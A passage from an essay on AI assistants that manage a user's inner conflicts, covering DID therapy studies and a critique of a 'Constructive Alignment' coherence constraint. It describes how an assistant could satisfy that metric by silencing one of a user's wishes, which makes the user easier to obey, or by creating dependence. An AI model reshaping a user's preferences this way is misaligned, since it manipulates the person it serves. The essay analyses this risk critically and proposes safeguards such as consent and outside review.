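| Unified Protocol | Patients learn to manage emotions, and therapists don't try to merge the identities | 5 | None still met the criteria for DID |
| Schema therapy | Patients come to see them as modes, and work to eliminate the punitive ones | 10 | 6 of 8 no longer met the criteria |
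| Cognitive behavioural therapy | Patients say goodbye to them | 1 | No longer met the criteria |

These results look far better, but they come from only 16 patients, with no separate comparison group, and Huntjens helped to run the study of schema therapy. The Unified Protocol result is the most relevant to the dispute because all five patients still experienced different states but now saw those states as aspects of themselves. If larger studies confirm this, people can recover from DID without fusing their identities. None of the studies that Bachrach and Huntjens review assigned some patients to fusion and others to cooperation, so nobody can yet say which works better.

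The farewell treatment also raises a moral question, which depends on whether identities have interests of their own. The patient imagines facing an identity, thanks it for its help during the trauma, tells it that she can now manage alone and waves goodbye. This is no worse than giving up a habit if identities are coping strategies, but if they have interests, the patient is choosing which of them to end.

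### What if the therapist is an AI?

None of these studies used an AI as the therapist, so their results, good or bad, may not apply to one. Clinicians diagnosed the patients in the PTSD programme and monitored them for harm. An assistant that Ana installed to manage her phone might not know that she had a history of psychosis, and could suggest a conversation between her parts even though she should never have one.

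Suggestion is another risk, since people will even defend choices they never made. If the assistant tells Ana that a lonely part of her is keeping her awake, she may find memories that fit and come to believe it. A safer assistant would let her bring up parts herself.

Kanwal and Tran add that people can become emotionally dependent on AI therapists and AI romantic partners as their main source of support. This would be a strange outcome for an assistant meant to help Ana manage herself. The assistant might reduce the conflict between her parts by becoming a confidant to both, but the conflict could return as soon as the service shut down.

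A useful trial would randomly assign people to a chatbot that uses the language of parts or to the same chatbot without it. To find out whether people had become more unified, researchers would need to question them when they were tempted and when they weren't. They should also check whether anyone's account of the past had changed, and what happened after people stopped using the chatbot.

### Putting a limit on inner conflict

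Kanwal and Tran have proposed a way to build unity into the definition of an aligned AI. In *Constructive Alignment*, which Kanwal and Tran presented at a workshop in January 2026, they describe four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Their AI tries to improve a person's wellbeing over time, but only in ways that satisfy several constraints. One of these, inner coherence, limits the total disagreement between the layers:

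Σ γᵗ · D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

θ is the state of the person's preferences at time t, s is her situation and what she believes about it, and D measures how much the layers disagree. The factor γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the most disagreement the designers will tolerate. The AI isn't rewarded for reducing conflict below ε.

Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of D open. One option they mention is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two layers would choose in the same way and, measured in bits, 1 if they would never choose the same thing. Suppose Ana's values would have her choose sleep 90% of the time and her short-term wants only 20% of the time. The divergence is then 0.40 bits. Her assistant could bring it down to zero in several ways:

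| What the assistant does | Values choose sleep | Wants choose sleep | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 90% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Helps the two meet halfway | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Silences her wish for videos | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Silences her wish for sleep | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The last three rows have the same score, so we can't tell from it whether Ana's wishes were reconciled or one of them disappeared. All three outcomes would also make the assistant's task easier, because a person who never contradicts herself is simple to obey. Armstrong's idea of nudging people towards a finished utility function has the same problem.

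The limit might even force the assistant to change her. Kanwal and Tran describe ε as the disagreement that the system may induce, but their formula counts all disagreement, including the conflict Ana had before she installed the assistant. With γ set to 1, her conflict over thirty ordinary nights adds up to about 12. If the designers had set ε at 6, the assistant would exceed the limit even if it left her alone. They could avoid this by counting only the conflict that the assistant adds.

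Some of the other constraints make silencing harder. One prohibits policies expected to worsen her factual errors, so the assistant couldn't invent a study about the dangers of television. It could still discourage her from watching videos by truthfully telling her every night how tired she would be.

Another requires her to endorse what happened, but it uses her preferences at the end of the period, which the assistant may have changed.

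Kanwal and Tran also limit how far the AI may move her preferences from where they would have been under a baseline such as minimal intervention. Whether this discourages silencing one side depends on how the designers measure distance. If they add up the changes to each layer, meeting halfway and silencing one side both count as a change of 0.7, because the layers start 70 percentage points apart. If they use straight-line distance, meeting halfway counts as 0.49 and silencing still counts as 0.7. Both formulas are standard, but only the second gives the assistant a reason to prefer compromise. Kanwal and Tran intend a further limit to control the speed of change, but as written it limits how far she is from the baseline at any moment, so the assistant could make the whole permitted change in one night.

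Kanwal and Tran's best protection is a principle they call empowerment under uncertainty. When a person's preferences conflict or are hard to estimate, the AI should keep her options open and avoid committing to one view of what she wants. That would count against removing either of Ana's wishes. But they don't give this principle a formula, and their example of restoring coherence works from the top down. Someone takes on more work to support his family, the work starts to damage family life, and he revises the goal of earning more. That makes sense for him, but an assistant that always revised the lower layer would favor whatever Ana called her values over videos.

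### Conflicts worth keeping

Being torn can be the right response to a hard choice. Suppose a company offers Ana a better job abroad while her father is ill. If the assistant talked her out of her guilt, she would decide faster and probably sleep better. But the guilt would also help make her phone him every evening after she moved, and come home if he got worse. Feldman and Hazlett's view that ambivalence can contribute to wellbeing is easiest to accept in cases like this, where the person has good reason for both wishes. Huckleberry Finn's conflict mattered even more, because it kept him from turning Jim in.

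The assistant should be more willing to help a person resolve a conflict that leaves both sides worse off, such as scrolling in bed and feeling guilty about it, than one that keeps her attentive to two things she cares about.

Becoming unified wouldn't end indecision. Someone with a single set of preferences can still get stuck between two options that are almost equally good, and a seller can then settle the choice with a 5% discount. For small decisions like this, the assistant could offer to toss a coin. If Ana is disappointed when it comes up "sleep", she has learned something about what she wants, and the assistant hasn't tried to change it.

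### When one part asks for help against another

At nine in the morning, Ana might ask the assistant to help her stop wanting videos altogether. This goes much further than asking it to block them. A block frustrates the Ana of 11:30, but she can still complain and ask for different rules. If the assistant removed the wish itself, the part of her that would object would no longer exist.

Sometimes it is right to get rid of a part. Schema therapists try to eliminate modes that repeat the insults of a patient's abuser, and few people would argue that such a mode should count as much as the patient's wish to live in peace. But it is easy to choose the wrong part. Sexual desire, ambition and competitiveness can seem selfish or irrational to the rest of a person, yet most people would be horrified if an AI quietly removed them.

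Removing a part can also have side effects. Sotala imagines a robot with one part that wants to bake cookies, one that wants to touch a hot stove and one that wants to prevent this. The cautious part doesn't care about cookies, but it learns to vote for them because two votes for baking beat one for the stove. If an engineer removed the part that wants cookies as a distraction, the other two would tie on whether to touch the stove. Ana's videos might likewise be preventing something worse, such as hours of lying awake worrying about her job.

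### Four safeguards

The assistant could ask each part for consent. For Ana, this means asking in the morning and at night, and making only the changes she accepts both times. She might agree to keep an hour free at seven in the evening and see whether she still wants to stay up. This would prevent one side from using the assistant against the other. But no part has much reason to agree to its own removal, so requiring every part's consent would also protect a voice that repeats an abuser's insults. The assistant also can't be sure that it has asked every part.

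Making every change reversible requires less theory. The assistant could try the free hour for two weeks, stop, and see whether the late nights return and whether Ana wants the hour back. This works well for routines but badly for desires, because someone who has stopped wanting videos has no reason to ask for the desire back. The assistant should therefore agree on a review date with Ana before the trial starts, and keep a record, in her own words, of what she enjoyed about those evenings.

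Information can favour one side, as it did for the woman who might have dropped her friend, so giving Ana information and letting her parts work out the result may be less respectful than it seems. In a stronger example from Sotala, most people would refuse to try heroin, even though they would learn exactly how pleasant it is, because they fear that knowing would make them want more. Some beliefs lose their hold once a person sees them clearly, and she is glad to be rid of them, but a true statement could also destroy something that gave her life meaning. The assistant should ask before it tells Ana anything likely to change what she wants. If it reports how she slept after each late night, it should also report how much she enjoyed the evening.

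An outside reviewer can catch what Ana can't see. A therapist or an independent auditor could check how well the assistant served each of her wishes. If she sleeps better and still watches the series with her brother on Fridays, she has probably reconciled her wishes to some degree. If she sleeps better but has stopped doing most things she used to enjoy, the reviewer should suspect that the assistant has suppressed some of her wishes. The reviewer shouldn't work for a company that profits from the result, and even an independent reviewer's own values will affect the judgment.

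Kanwal and Tran suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. By that standard, a bedtime reminder needs little more than an off switch. An assistant that talks to Ana every day for years about what kind of person she wants to be would need all four safeguards.
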